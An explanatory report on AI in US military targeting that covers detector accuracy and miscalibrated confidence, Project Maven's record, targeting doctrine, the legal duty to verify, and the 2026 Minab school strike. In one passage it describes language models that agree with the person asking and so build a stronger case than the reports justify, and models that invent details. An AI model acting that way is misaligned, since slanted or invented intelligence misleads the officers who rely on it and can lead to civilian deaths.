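*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, reports a test that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in December 2021. An experimental target recognition program did well when the sensor viewed the scene at a slant and there was only one surface-to-surface missile to find. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" when testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above.

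A missile on its launcher has visible wheels and a long profile from the side, but from above it is a narrow rectangle, much like a parked truck. A model that learned the side profile has few familiar features to identify it by from above. The testers changed the sensor and the number of missiles as well as the angle, so the result doesn't show how much each change mattered.

The program also reported 90 percent confidence in its answers. Training a detector does not ensure that its confidence score matches its chance of being right. Developers can check the match by grouping detections by score. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. In Simpson's test the number would have been about 25, assuming he meant the share of detections that were right, so an analyst who trusted the scores would have expected about 10 errors in 100 detections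 and gotten about 75.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this problem, because many wrong answers have high scores too. Developers can adjust the scores using new images with known answers, but the images have to come from the kind of place where the model will be used.

Simpson blamed the training data and still wanted the Air Force to pursue AI for this purpose. He was describing an experiment when he gave the 25 percent figure, though Military Times later called it the program's accuracy "in real conditions". His figures are a good example of a failure that can still happen, but they don't show how well current models perform.

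More varied data is the obvious remedy. Carmakers can get it by filming more streets, but militaries can't easily film Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Some researchers therefore generate artificial images from real ones, while others photograph the same objects many times. Naval Aviation News (2026) reports that a US Navy laboratory is changing the targets and viewing them with different sensors to learn how material, weather and sensor type affect what a detector receives. Coasts are difficult partly because a single pixel may cover part of a vehicle and part of the beach, which mixes their signals.

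### Correct detections that make bad targets

A model can describe an image correctly and still produce a bad target if the image is old. Suppose 10 percent of the remaining vehicles parked in an area drive away each hour. After six hours, 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, are still where the image shows them. The delay doesn't change the detector's score on the image, so testing the detector wouldn't reveal the problem. Buildings change use more slowly, but records about them may go uncorrected for years.

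The position can be wrong even when the label and the date are right. Mark Munsell of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that analyzes satellite and drone images and runs Maven's imagery work, said that some commanders expected the system to identify every object correctly and place it within two meters, so that they could use precision-guided weapons (Via Satellite, 2023). If a camera is 5 kilometers from a truck, an error of 0.1 degree in the recorded angle moves the truck about 9 meters on the map.

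Equipment can also give the position of the wrong thing. Manson described to Hendrix a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which the battery ran out on a device American forces were using. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans who had called in the strike. The device had no AI, but a model that takes coordinates from such equipment would pass on the same mistake.

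Accidental labeling errors can cause a detector to make mistakes, much as poisoned data does, and they also distort its test results. If 5 percent of the labels in the test images are wrong, a perfect detector will score only 95 percent, and one that has learned to repeat the labelers' mistakes may score higher. An independent team can find the errors by labeling the test images from better evidence, such as a visit to the site.

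A targeting system can misclassify an object that resembles the wrong category. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defense system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen in the jet. According to Brookings, a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the system classified targets, the rules for firing and the Tornado's failure to broadcast its identity. The Patriot's software long predates today's detectors, but they can make the same kind of mistake.

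### Invented details

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a plausible unit name or map reference that appears in none of the reports it was given. Researchers call this hallucination. An analyst can check a detector's box against the image under it in seconds, but identifying an invented detail takes longer because the analyst has to search the source reports to confirm that it isn't there.

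Longer summaries are more likely to contain an error. If a briefing makes 20 separate statements and each has a 98 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so about one such briefing in three would contain at least one false statement.

Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss two further weaknesses in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. Models tend to agree with the person asking, so an officer who asks for evidence that a warehouse stores missiles may get a stronger case than the reports justify. They can also become less accurate over time, usually because the world has changed since their training. Manson mentions having the model check its own answer first. This may catch some mistakes, but a model that invented a detail may also accept it when checking.

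AI tools that propose plans of attack have had similar trouble. In a 2025 Air Force test, they took about 10 seconds to do work that took people 16 minutes, but the plans weren't all "completely viable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes gains for human teams that used AI in this series of tests, but also some bad or nonsensical options. Luke Cropsey, the general in charge of the Air Force's battle-network programs, favored narrow uses where people still have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like. People can then easily reject a nonsensical plan, but a plan that looks sensible and relies on a tanker aircraft that isn't there is more dangerous.

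### Public figures on Maven's accuracy

Munsell told Via Satellite that Maven's detection performance was classified. The best-known public comparison is from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven's AI about 60 percent. The Kyiv Independent relayed that the AI's rate fell to 30 percent in snow.

These figures measure how often the answer was right when there was a tank to identify. They don't include false alarms, so nobody can calculate Maven's precision from them. A drop like the one in snow can matter a great deal where targets are rare. In the example of 10,000 objects, a detector that found only 30 of the 100 military vehicles and still flagged 495 civilian objects would have a precision of 6 percent.

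Maven's first models were worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), also citing the book, puts the first generation's accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions below 30 percent, and at times below 10. The models processed each frame of video separately, so a box would flicker on and off as they detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. They also marked far too many things, and the operators soon stopped using them.

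Retraining can improve a model quickly. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models weren't adapted to snow, Ukrainian terrain or tanks. Manson told Bateman that the Americans collected more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the models overnight, partly on images of the long line of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv. The models then began to find tanks. An accuracy figure can therefore go out of date within weeks, and a model newly trained to find tanks in snow may need retraining by summer.

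More recent official statements give outsiders less to check. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for Maven. In 2025 NGA's director said the agency had created formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", a document that describes a model and its limits. The director also said the agency had accredited two imagery models, one of them in Maven (MeriTalk). Accreditation is evidence that a model met the agency's criteria, but it doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

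Manson's reporting from 2026 suggests that recognition on board drones is harder still. She said efforts to put automatic target recognition on American attack drones had not succeeded. Demonstration videos showed that Maven's models could sometimes recognize Chinese destroyers, but the models were difficult to run on different companies' drones. On small drone boats, sea spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship.

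### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, and the Intercept, an American news site, published a joint analysis. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's AI arrived there, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. The counts come from Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

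| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

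The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The share was one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) in one period and one in five of 153 (about 31) in the other. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

American policy also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike wouldn't injure or kill noncombatants. The US command for Africa could then attack anyone it judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that fewer agencies had to vet a strike. Shabibi acknowledges the looser rules and also points to approval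 of strikes lower down the chain of command and greater use of private contractors.

Even without AI, any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk to civilians. The timing makes their effects even harder to separate from AI's, because about nine months of the "before" period fell under the looser rules and part of the "after" period had little or no AI. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it, and used it only later with a contractor's help.

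A fair test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes significant conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible". The analysis correctly finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy, but so much else changed that the same data could hardly have shown an improvement either.

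The casualty counts are also in dispute. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from reports that the group considers fair or US forces have confirmed. US forces had confirmed only five deaths. The two minimums in the new analysis total 104 for just four years, more than the old page's minimum for the whole campaign, so the analysis must use newer records or include weaker reports. If local reporting of strikes improved between the two periods, part of the increase would reflect better counting.

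The article contains no Pentagon response, according to Bot Mutiny. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and the Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians in them. The statement, as Bot Mutiny relays it, includes no data on civilian harm.

### The van at Barisha

Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven reportedly played a direct part. On the night of October 26, 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was aimed at the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

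The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. Barakat told NPR, the American public radio network, that the three were farm laborers driving home from an olive press.

The US military maintained that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots. Its own confidential report, which NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon, undermines that account. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) found that the warning shots landed 15 to 20 meters in front of the van. At 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

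A pilot took an explosion after the first hit as a sign that the van was carrying weapons, but the report couldn't establish what had exploded. An official wrote in a 2020 email that nobody had fired from the van, contrary to early reports. An analyst recommended a secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants, but US Central Command later found no record that anyone had written one. The investigators apparently never contacted Barakat.

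Central Command told NPR in 2023 that it considered the allegations "not credible". It began a second review after NPR's reporting and calls from members of Congress to reopen the case. In 2024 it said the review was nearly finished (NPR, *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians*, 2024). According to Shabibi, the military never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true, Maven detected the van correctly, and the people who judged it hostile were wrong. An accuracy test would count the detection as a success. Those people had a minute or two to decide what the van's movement meant. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, told NPR that he would call the mistake misidentification. A more accurate detector wouldn't have prevented it, because detecting a vehicle doesn't show who is inside. Without Maven, however, the van might have gone unnoticed.

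### Evidence that AI helps

Maven's first success in Somalia came during a live raid, when a model spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts watching the video had seen. Manson told Hendrix that noticing such a person could save American troops' lives. The detection persuaded even some doubters on the project, although she says the technology remained unreliable for years.

The case for AI should compare it with actual human performance. In the 2024 figures, soldiers failed to identify a tank correctly 16 percent of the time. If people and the model erred independently, both would miss only 0.16 × 0.40, or about 6 percent, of tanks. But both probably have trouble with the same hidden or blurred tanks, so the gain would be smaller, and the model's false alarms would add work.

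Maven's supporters also point to disasters that happened without it. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who argued that they would have lived if resistance at Google hadn't delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another veteran of the project said an algorithm would never have taken a shot he saw in 2011, when American forces fired on their own side. Both men had helped to build Maven, and their claims can't be tested, but better detection could plausibly help to prevent such errors. A model that detected a child entering a courtyard would give a crew a reason to stop, if its developers had trained it to look for civilians as well as targets.

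The strongest evidence of a military benefit comes from Ukraine. After the early problems were fixed, American staff using Maven sent Ukrainian forces up to 70 possible targets on some days, and 267 on the busiest. Ukraine could hit many of them with American rockets. The numbers don't measure how many of the targets were correct, but officers kept using the system and other commands adopted it, which suggests they found the information useful.

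AI also lets staff examine information that they would otherwise ignore. Joseph Votel, the general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of what they collected "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that computer vision helped analysts sort through 40 percent more images in a year. The NGA's director said that Maven had helped one targeting cell cut the time between detecting and engaging a target from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). Faster targeting can also improve accuracy, because a mobile target has less time to leave.

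Past failures may also have made the military too cautious about using newer, better models. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, argues that older recognition software, which was sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, convinced many people that only human analysts could interpret complex scenes. Readers can make the same mistake if they judge current models by the 2021 and 2024 figures.

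Whether better detection reduces civilian deaths depends on how commanders use it. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people always said AI would save lives without specifying how. It could do so by reducing the share of strikes that hit the wrong target. If that share halves and the number of strikes stays the same, the number of wrong strikes also halves. But AI can also make many more strikes possible. Language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026). If the error rate halves while the number of strikes triples, the number of wrong strikes rises by half.

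## What has to be checked before a target is struck?

A military can reduce wrong strikes by rejecting bad targets before anyone fires. American doctrine divides this work into steps, each of which answers a different question. Much of the public detail comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016). This instruction is a decade old, so the Pentagon may have changed the deadlines and thresholds since. In *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) highlighted the instruction's warning that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

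The doctrine is older than most of the AI now in use and doesn't list AI errors, so the last column of this table shows how each step applies to the kinds of error described in earlier sections.

| Step | Question | AI error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | What is this, and what does it do for the enemy? | A label with no evidence behind it |
| Vetting | Is the information about it accurate? | A wrong identity or an invented detail |
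| Validation | May we lawfully strike it, and would that help? | A correct detection of something that isn't a military target |
| Precise location | Where exactly is it? | Coordinates shifted by a camera error or false navigation signals |
| Positive identification | Is the object in view the one we mean? | An old image, or reports of two vehicles merged into one |
| No-strike check | Is this place protected? | A hospital or school marked as military |
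| Estimate of civilian harm | Who else would the weapon hurt? | People nearby whom the model wasn't trained to look for |
| Last check before release | Has anything changed? | A target that has moved, or a bus that has just arrived |

Staff can carry out several steps at once, and they don't always follow this order.

### The target folder

Target development begins when someone nominates an object. Staff open an electronic folder and record what the object is, where it is, what it does for the enemy and what would probably happen if it stopped working. A detector can label and locate a warehouse, but its output doesn't show what is stored inside. A language model could fill in the remaining fields with fluent text, so a reviewer learns more from the listed sources than from the description.

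For vetting, the command sends the folder to the CIA, the NSA and the Pentagon's main agencies for all-source analysis and imagery. They vote on nine elements, including the target's identity, location, function and sources. The Joint Chiefs of Staff normally allow 10 working days for vetting, or 48 hours for an urgent request, and recommend batches of about 20 targets. The Iran war averaged about 340 targets a day. The agencies would have needed to vet 17 batches a day to match that rate, although planners had presumably prepared many of the targets in advance.

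Commanders may skip vetting, though the Joint Chiefs advise against it. Doctrine from 2018 reserves vetting mainly for targets that staff could easily mischaracterize or that also serve civilians, because the agencies can't examine every target. This saves effort but depends on someone recognizing those targets. If a model labels a school as a barracks with high confidence, the staff may see no reason to ask for a second opinion.

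The instruction contains a fictional sample folder with the kind of mistakes vetting should catch. The target is listed as an intercontinental missile in one field and a Cisco router with four USB ports in another. A nearby mosque is listed as 432 feet to the northwest in one place and 432 feet to the south-southwest in another. These errors probably come from careless editing of a template, and they aren't evidence about real folders. But in the sample votes, two agencies approve the folder without comment. Software could find contradictions like these in seconds. This would be a fairly safe use of AI, because a false alarm would take someone only a few minutes to check.

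The imagery agency's vote in the same sample is more useful. The agency agrees to the target but asks the staff to relabel an "Unidentified Area" as a "Recreation Area" and add it to the list of civilian concerns. A system with only "confirm" and "reject" buttons would have had no place for that comment.

### Permission to strike

Operations staff and lawyers validate each target. A lawyer gives advice, and an officer with the necessary authority, usually a general or admiral, decides. They do this twice, once to put the target on a list for planning and again, closer to the strike, to approve it for attack. If an AI tool shows the same "validated" mark for both, a user could mistake a place on a planning list for permission to fire.

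Validation can stop a strike on something the model identified correctly but the law protects, such as an army ambulance. It is much less likely to catch a wrong label, because the lawyer applies the law to the facts in the target folder. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law (the law of war), warns that commanders and lawyers rely heavily on intelligence assessments of all kinds, and that giving too much weight to vague or incorrect ones may make them too confident about a target's identity or the likely harm to civilians.

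Approval also expires, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff leave each command to set the limit on how old the supporting intelligence may be. Once a target passes that limit, staff must tell the officer who validated it, and the target should be vetted and validated again before it returns to a list. The Joint Chiefs also require staff to review the maps and images in a folder every five years during routine planning, and as quickly as possible before operations in a crisis. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong adds a new "revalidated" date. A folder can therefore have a recent review date but much older evidence, so a reader needs to see both dates.

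### Coordinates and identity

A building's database coordinates mark its approximate center and carry the warning "for reference only". Aiming a precision weapon requires a certified analyst to measure a point on suitable imagery and state the margin of error at 90 percent confidence, so about one measured point in ten may be off by more than the stated margin.

Analysts give these coordinates to a thousandth of a second of arc, which is about 3 centimeters of latitude on the ground. An AI model can print a position with just as many digits even if a small error in the camera's angle has moved it by 9 meters. The record therefore needs a stated error, because the number of digits doesn't show how accurate the position is. Analysts can detect a shifted coordinate by measuring the position on separate reference imagery. If the target is a truck that arrived this morning and isn't in that imagery,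 they can measure from the bend in the road beside it.

Positive identification means establishing from observed characteristics, such as a vehicle's shape or radio signals, that an object is what the staff think it is. It can catch a fusion error, such as a record that describes a tank when the camera shows a truck. It fails if the crew sees only the box that the same model drew earlier. It also may not reveal who is inside a vehicle, as the strike on the van at Barisha showed.

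### Protected places and people nearby

The no-strike list contains places and things that the law or American policy protects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) puts hospitals, schools, religious buildings, refugee camps and dams in the most sensitive category, and homes, markets, stadiums and power stations in a less sensitive one. Staff compare the no-strike list with the target lists whenever one of them changes, and they check every fleeting target against the no-strike list.

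Comparing the lists can't catch every mistake, because both are kept in the same intelligence database. Staff start a no-strike list by searching that database for the codes of protected places, such as 43410 for hospitals. If somebody has filed a school under a military code, the search will miss it and the comparison will show no conflict.

The instruction offers a partial remedy: commands may add a place to the no-strike list before anyone has verified it. AI could help by searching public maps and websites for schools and clinics that the database lacks. More false alarms would be acceptable in this search than in target detection, which requires very few, because wrongly listing a place usually delays a strike instead of causing one. Too many would eventually make the list useless, so somebody still has to review the additions.

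The estimate of civilian harm follows five questions, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a version for cyber and other non-kinetic means:

- Has someone positively identified the target?
- Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
- Would another weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
- How many civilian casualties should the staff expect?
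- Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

For ordinary weapons, analysts work through up to five levels of increasing detail. At the last level, they estimate casualties from population density tables, which can differ by time of day. In the sample folder for the fictional missile, the estimate is 13 people by day and 20 by night.

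Estimating civilian harm makes staff look at the target's surroundings, which a detector trained only on tanks won't do. But the estimate depends on the target's label. If the target folder describes a school as a barracks, staff will probably count civilians in the houses around it and leave out the children inside.

Images used for the estimate should be no more than 90 days old, although a commander may extend the limit to 180 days if nothing suggests that the area has changed. The limit doesn't apply to the intelligence database, so an analyst can meet the rule with a recent image even if nobody has checked the target's label in the database for years.

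The Pentagon has also begun to use AI for these checks. It reported that a new layer in Maven shows information about civilians, and that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object in *Testing the Limits* that saving time isn't the same as improving accuracy, and they see no public evidence yet that these tools have reduced harm.

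### Planned strikes and fleeting targets

A planned target, such as a bridge or a command post, can go through all of these steps over days or weeks. A fleeting target, such as a mobile missile launcher, appears during operations and may be gone within the hour. Under American doctrine, staff are expected to apply the same diligence in both cases but can work with less detail about a fleeting target. They find it, fix its position, track it, decide how to strike it, attack and assess the result. One aircraft with a camera and weapons can do nearly all of this, with a much shorter approval process.

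Outsiders can't tell exactly which checks remain when time is short, because the detailed manual, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution. ALSSA, a center that writes shared procedures for the military services, produced the manual.

The likely AI errors also differ. For a planned target, the main danger is outdated information, since a building's use can change while its target folder stays the same. For a fleeting target, the image is usually recent, but the identification may depend on one sensor and one model. Tracking adds another risk. If a drone loses sight of a truck behind a hill, doctrine requires the crew to establish the truck's position again. If tracking software picks up a different truck on the far side, the map may show one unbroken line, so nobody realizes that the crew needs to do this.

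Just before release, someone should confirm that the target is still there, that no civilians have arrived and that the coordinates in the weapon match those in the order. This check becomes less reliable during the weapon's flight. A cruise missile flying at 240 meters per second takes about 14 minutes to cover 200 kilometers, and new information during that time is useful only if someone can redirect the missile.

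### The legal duty to verify

Many of these steps help fulfil a legal duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, take constant care to spare civilians, and stop an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

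Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of an American strike on an Iranian school in 2026, treats failure to verify a target as a violation in its own right, separate from the ban on attacking civilians. A military staff that strikes every target an AI detector marks, without checking, could therefore breach the duty to verify even if every detection is correct. If the staff checks everything it can, it may still hit the wrong building without breaching that duty.

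The Joint Chiefs of Staff define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", given the information reasonably available at the time and all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. Britain used almost the same words when it joined the protocol in 1998. Waiting for a second drone may not be feasible if a launcher is about to fire, but getting a new image of a building that has stood in the same place for twenty years nearly always is. Just Security argues that the duty requires at least reasonably current data, and that this is hard to dispute for a fixed site that satellites can photograph.

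The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol. But customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding, applies whether or not a state has signed a particular treaty, and according to Just Security it includes the duty to verify. The American definition of "feasible" suggests that parties and non-parties differ fairly little on this point. However, the United States holds that an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful meets the obligation, even if the belief was wrong.

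Much of the argument about AI-derived targets is over what makes such a belief reasonable. An officer may sincerely trust a score of 0.93, but whether that trust is reasonable depends on what the officer knows about the score, such as whether anyone has compared it with real results in similar terrain.

The law doesn't set a percentage for how certain an attacker must be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a threshold, at which an attacker is "certain enough". Confidence scores make such a threshold easy to write into software, but they reflect how closely an object resembles a model's training images. The legal test is whether the object contributes to military action now, and a former barracks can look exactly like a barracks. In cases of doubt, the protocol presumes that places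 normally used by civilians, such as schools, are civilian.

### Does AI raise or lower the standard?

Legal writers have applied the duty of verification to AI. Just Security argues that nobody can delegate verification to an algorithm, and that a targeting officer, lawyer or commander must remain accountable when a target is approved. It also warns that AI could "launder" an old mistake, because a label copied from a database looks like a new finding once it appears in an AI system's output.

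Shoker, a former head of geopolitics at OpenAI, and Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, worry that AI proposes targets faster than people can verify them, a problem discussed in a later section. But they also argue that technology can raise the standard an attacker has to meet if it makes more precautions feasible. For example, an army whose software can search a year of satellite images for playgrounds in one minute will have trouble claiming that it had no time to check.

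A standard based on what is practicable seems to imply that a well-equipped army may owe civilians more checks than a poor one. That is awkward, but it is probably better than excusing everyone from a check that only some can perform. The duty also depends on what a particular unit can use on the day, since a battalion cut off by jamming can't search an archive at headquarters.

It is harder to settle whether an attacker may cite a lack of time that it caused itself. Shoker and Dorsey say that speeding up attacks without first understanding the civilian surroundings raises doubts about whether the attacker took precautions at all. A commander could reply that speed is sometimes a military necessity, and the definition of "feasible" does include military considerations. That reply is convincing when launchers are firing at a city, but much less so when the target is a warehouse that would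 still be there next week.

### When two checks make the same mistake

A second check greatly improves a target list if it makes different mistakes from the first. The detector in the earlier example flagged 90 military vehicles and 495 civilian objects. Suppose an equally accurate second check examines only those 585 and passes 90 percent of the military vehicles and 5 percent of the civilian objects. That leaves 81 military vehicles and about 25 civilian objects, raising precision from about 15 percent to about 77 percent.

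Now suppose that both checks wrongly pass the same half of the false detections, perhaps because they misclassify tractors under camouflage nets as military. Those 247.5 detections remain, along with 5 percent of the other 247.5. That leaves about 260 false detections, and precision is only about 24 percent.

The table adds a third check of the same quality, and assumes that the same half of the false detections fools it too.

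| Checks passed | Correct detections left | False ones left if errors are independent | Precision | False ones left if half are shared | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 495 | 15% | 495 | 15% |
| Two | 81 | 25 | 77% | 260 | 24% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 98% | 248 | 23% |

When the checks share errors, the third check makes the list slightly worse, because it removes eight real vehicles but only about 12 of the 260 false ones. Even if only 12 percent of the original false detections pass both of the first two checks, about half of the remaining detections are false.

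These figures assume that the error rates stay the same for the objects that reach the second check, although these may be harder to judge than average. They also assume that the checks lose real vehicles independently, even when they share false alarms, and that no check recovers the 10 vehicles the detector missed. With a precision of 77 percent, almost one object in four would still be civilian, so passing two such checks wouldn't by itself justify a strike.

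Checks on a target can easily lose their independence without anyone noticing. Two models trained on the same images may learn the same wrong cue. Analysts who look at the same blurred frame are missing the same detail, and one who can see a colleague's answer may repeat it. Better checks use a different kind of sensor, send the data to headquarters by a different route, and have a reviewer give an opinion before seeing the model's label.

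In Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the defense analyst Branko Ruzic imagines an AI system that marks a convoy as hostile with 92 percent confidence. The strike stops only because a separate intelligence cell, working from delayed voice reports, recognizes allied soldiers in unmarked vehicles. This is a good check because the voice reports hadn't passed through the model.

### The false missile warning of 1979

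On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack, as did screens at the Pentagon and other command posts. Fighter jets took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without the president on board.

The missiles were simulated. Data for a test scenario had gotten into the live warning system, which processed it as real. The attack looked convincing because the scenario's designers had meant it to be realistic.

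Officers contacted the crews of the satellites and radars that supplied data to the warning system. None had detected a launch, and within minutes NORAD concluded there was no attack.

The command posts' screens agreed only because they all showed the output of the same system. The sensor crews' reports were useful because the test data had entered the system downstream of the sensors. If it had entered at the sensors, the same phone calls might have confirmed the false attack. NORAD later removed the cause by building a separate facility for tests, rather than relying on officers to catch the next mistake.

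Targeting staff rarely have as many sensors to check against. A large missile attack should show up on several satellites and radars, while a truck under trees may appear on only one drone's camera. Staff can still use the same method, which is to go back to the evidence from before the software combined it and ask someone who hasn't seen the combined picture.

### Seven questions for one record

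No public American document sets out a checklist for an individual AI-derived target. Staff could build one from the steps above, the legal duty and Ruzic's proposals. Those proposals include showing users how old the sensor data is, where it came from and when someone last compared the model's training data with current conditions.

Suppose the vehicle under the trees now appears on the map as "tank, hostile, 0.93, updated 06:10". The table shows what a check might find.

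| Question | What the staff find |
|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | One frame of drone video, which is still available |
| How old is it? | The drone filmed the vehicle at 00:10. Software updated the record at 06:10. |
| What has changed it since? | Software calculated the position and attached a radio report. An analyst then moved the symbol 60 meters. |
| Which model was it, and what are its limits? | A version retrained four days ago on wrecks in open country, with no test in woodland |
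| What confirms it independently? | The radio report, which could belong to another vehicle. The morning briefing repeats the record and doesn't count. |
| Are there signs of civilian use? | A farm 80 meters away, with tractors in last month's images |
| Who may reject it? | The intelligence officer on duty, without asking permission |

The officer should send the record back because it looked six hours newer than it was, and the only support for the label is a radio report that may concern something else. These problems don't prove that the vehicle isn't a tank. A new drone pass would show whether the vehicle is still there and could also show whether anyone is working near it. Someone could then check the identification by examining the new video without seeing the model's label, or by using a radar image.

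A missing answer, such as an unknown image time, should count against a record. How long the staff should spend filling the gaps depends on what is feasible. If the target is a vehicle that is shelling a village, they may have to do without a full history of the record, but they still need to know what the vehicle is and whether civilians are beside it.

The right to reject a target matters only if the officer can use it. If accepting a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a phone call to a colonel, tired staff will accept more targets. The officer should also record the reason for rejecting a target, because removing it from the map doesn't correct the model that produced it.

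When several records fail for the same reason, for example because the model keeps labeling tractors as tanks, someone needs the authority to switch the model off. In Small Wars Journal, Ruzic proposes that commanders decide in advance who has this authority and how their units will return to working by hand. He also wants logs of the sensor data and model inputs that nobody can alter, so that investigators can find out whether the error came from the sensor, the model or the people.

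## Why did checks fail before the Minab school strike?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab during school hours, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and American target records still listed it as military. Officials and reporters have described failures at most of the steps that should have caught the mistake. Nearly all of these accounts rely on unnamed sources, because the Pentagon hasn't published its investigation.

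### How a naval building became a school

The base belongs to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a military force that reports to the supreme leader. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to show that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls turned blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

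The Shajareh Tayyebeh school had a website. Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, cite archived copies that place the school beside a Guard compound. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from local families. Officers' children are civilians, so their attendance did not affect the school's legal protection.

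The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps American commands develop targets, still had the building coded as military. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the Times that officers at US Central Command used that entry to create the coordinates for the strike. Investigators didn't yet know whether DIA had newer information. The agency had paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy. When the navy became a top target in 2026, planners needed records that there had been little reason to keep current.

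### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff decided to send the children home. A resident told Amnesty International that staff started calling parents at around 10. The government closed schools nationwide some 15 minutes later. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* also cites the provincial governor, who put the strike at 10:45. The Associated Press reports that one father had already collected his 10-year-old son and was at the supermarket when he heard the explosions.

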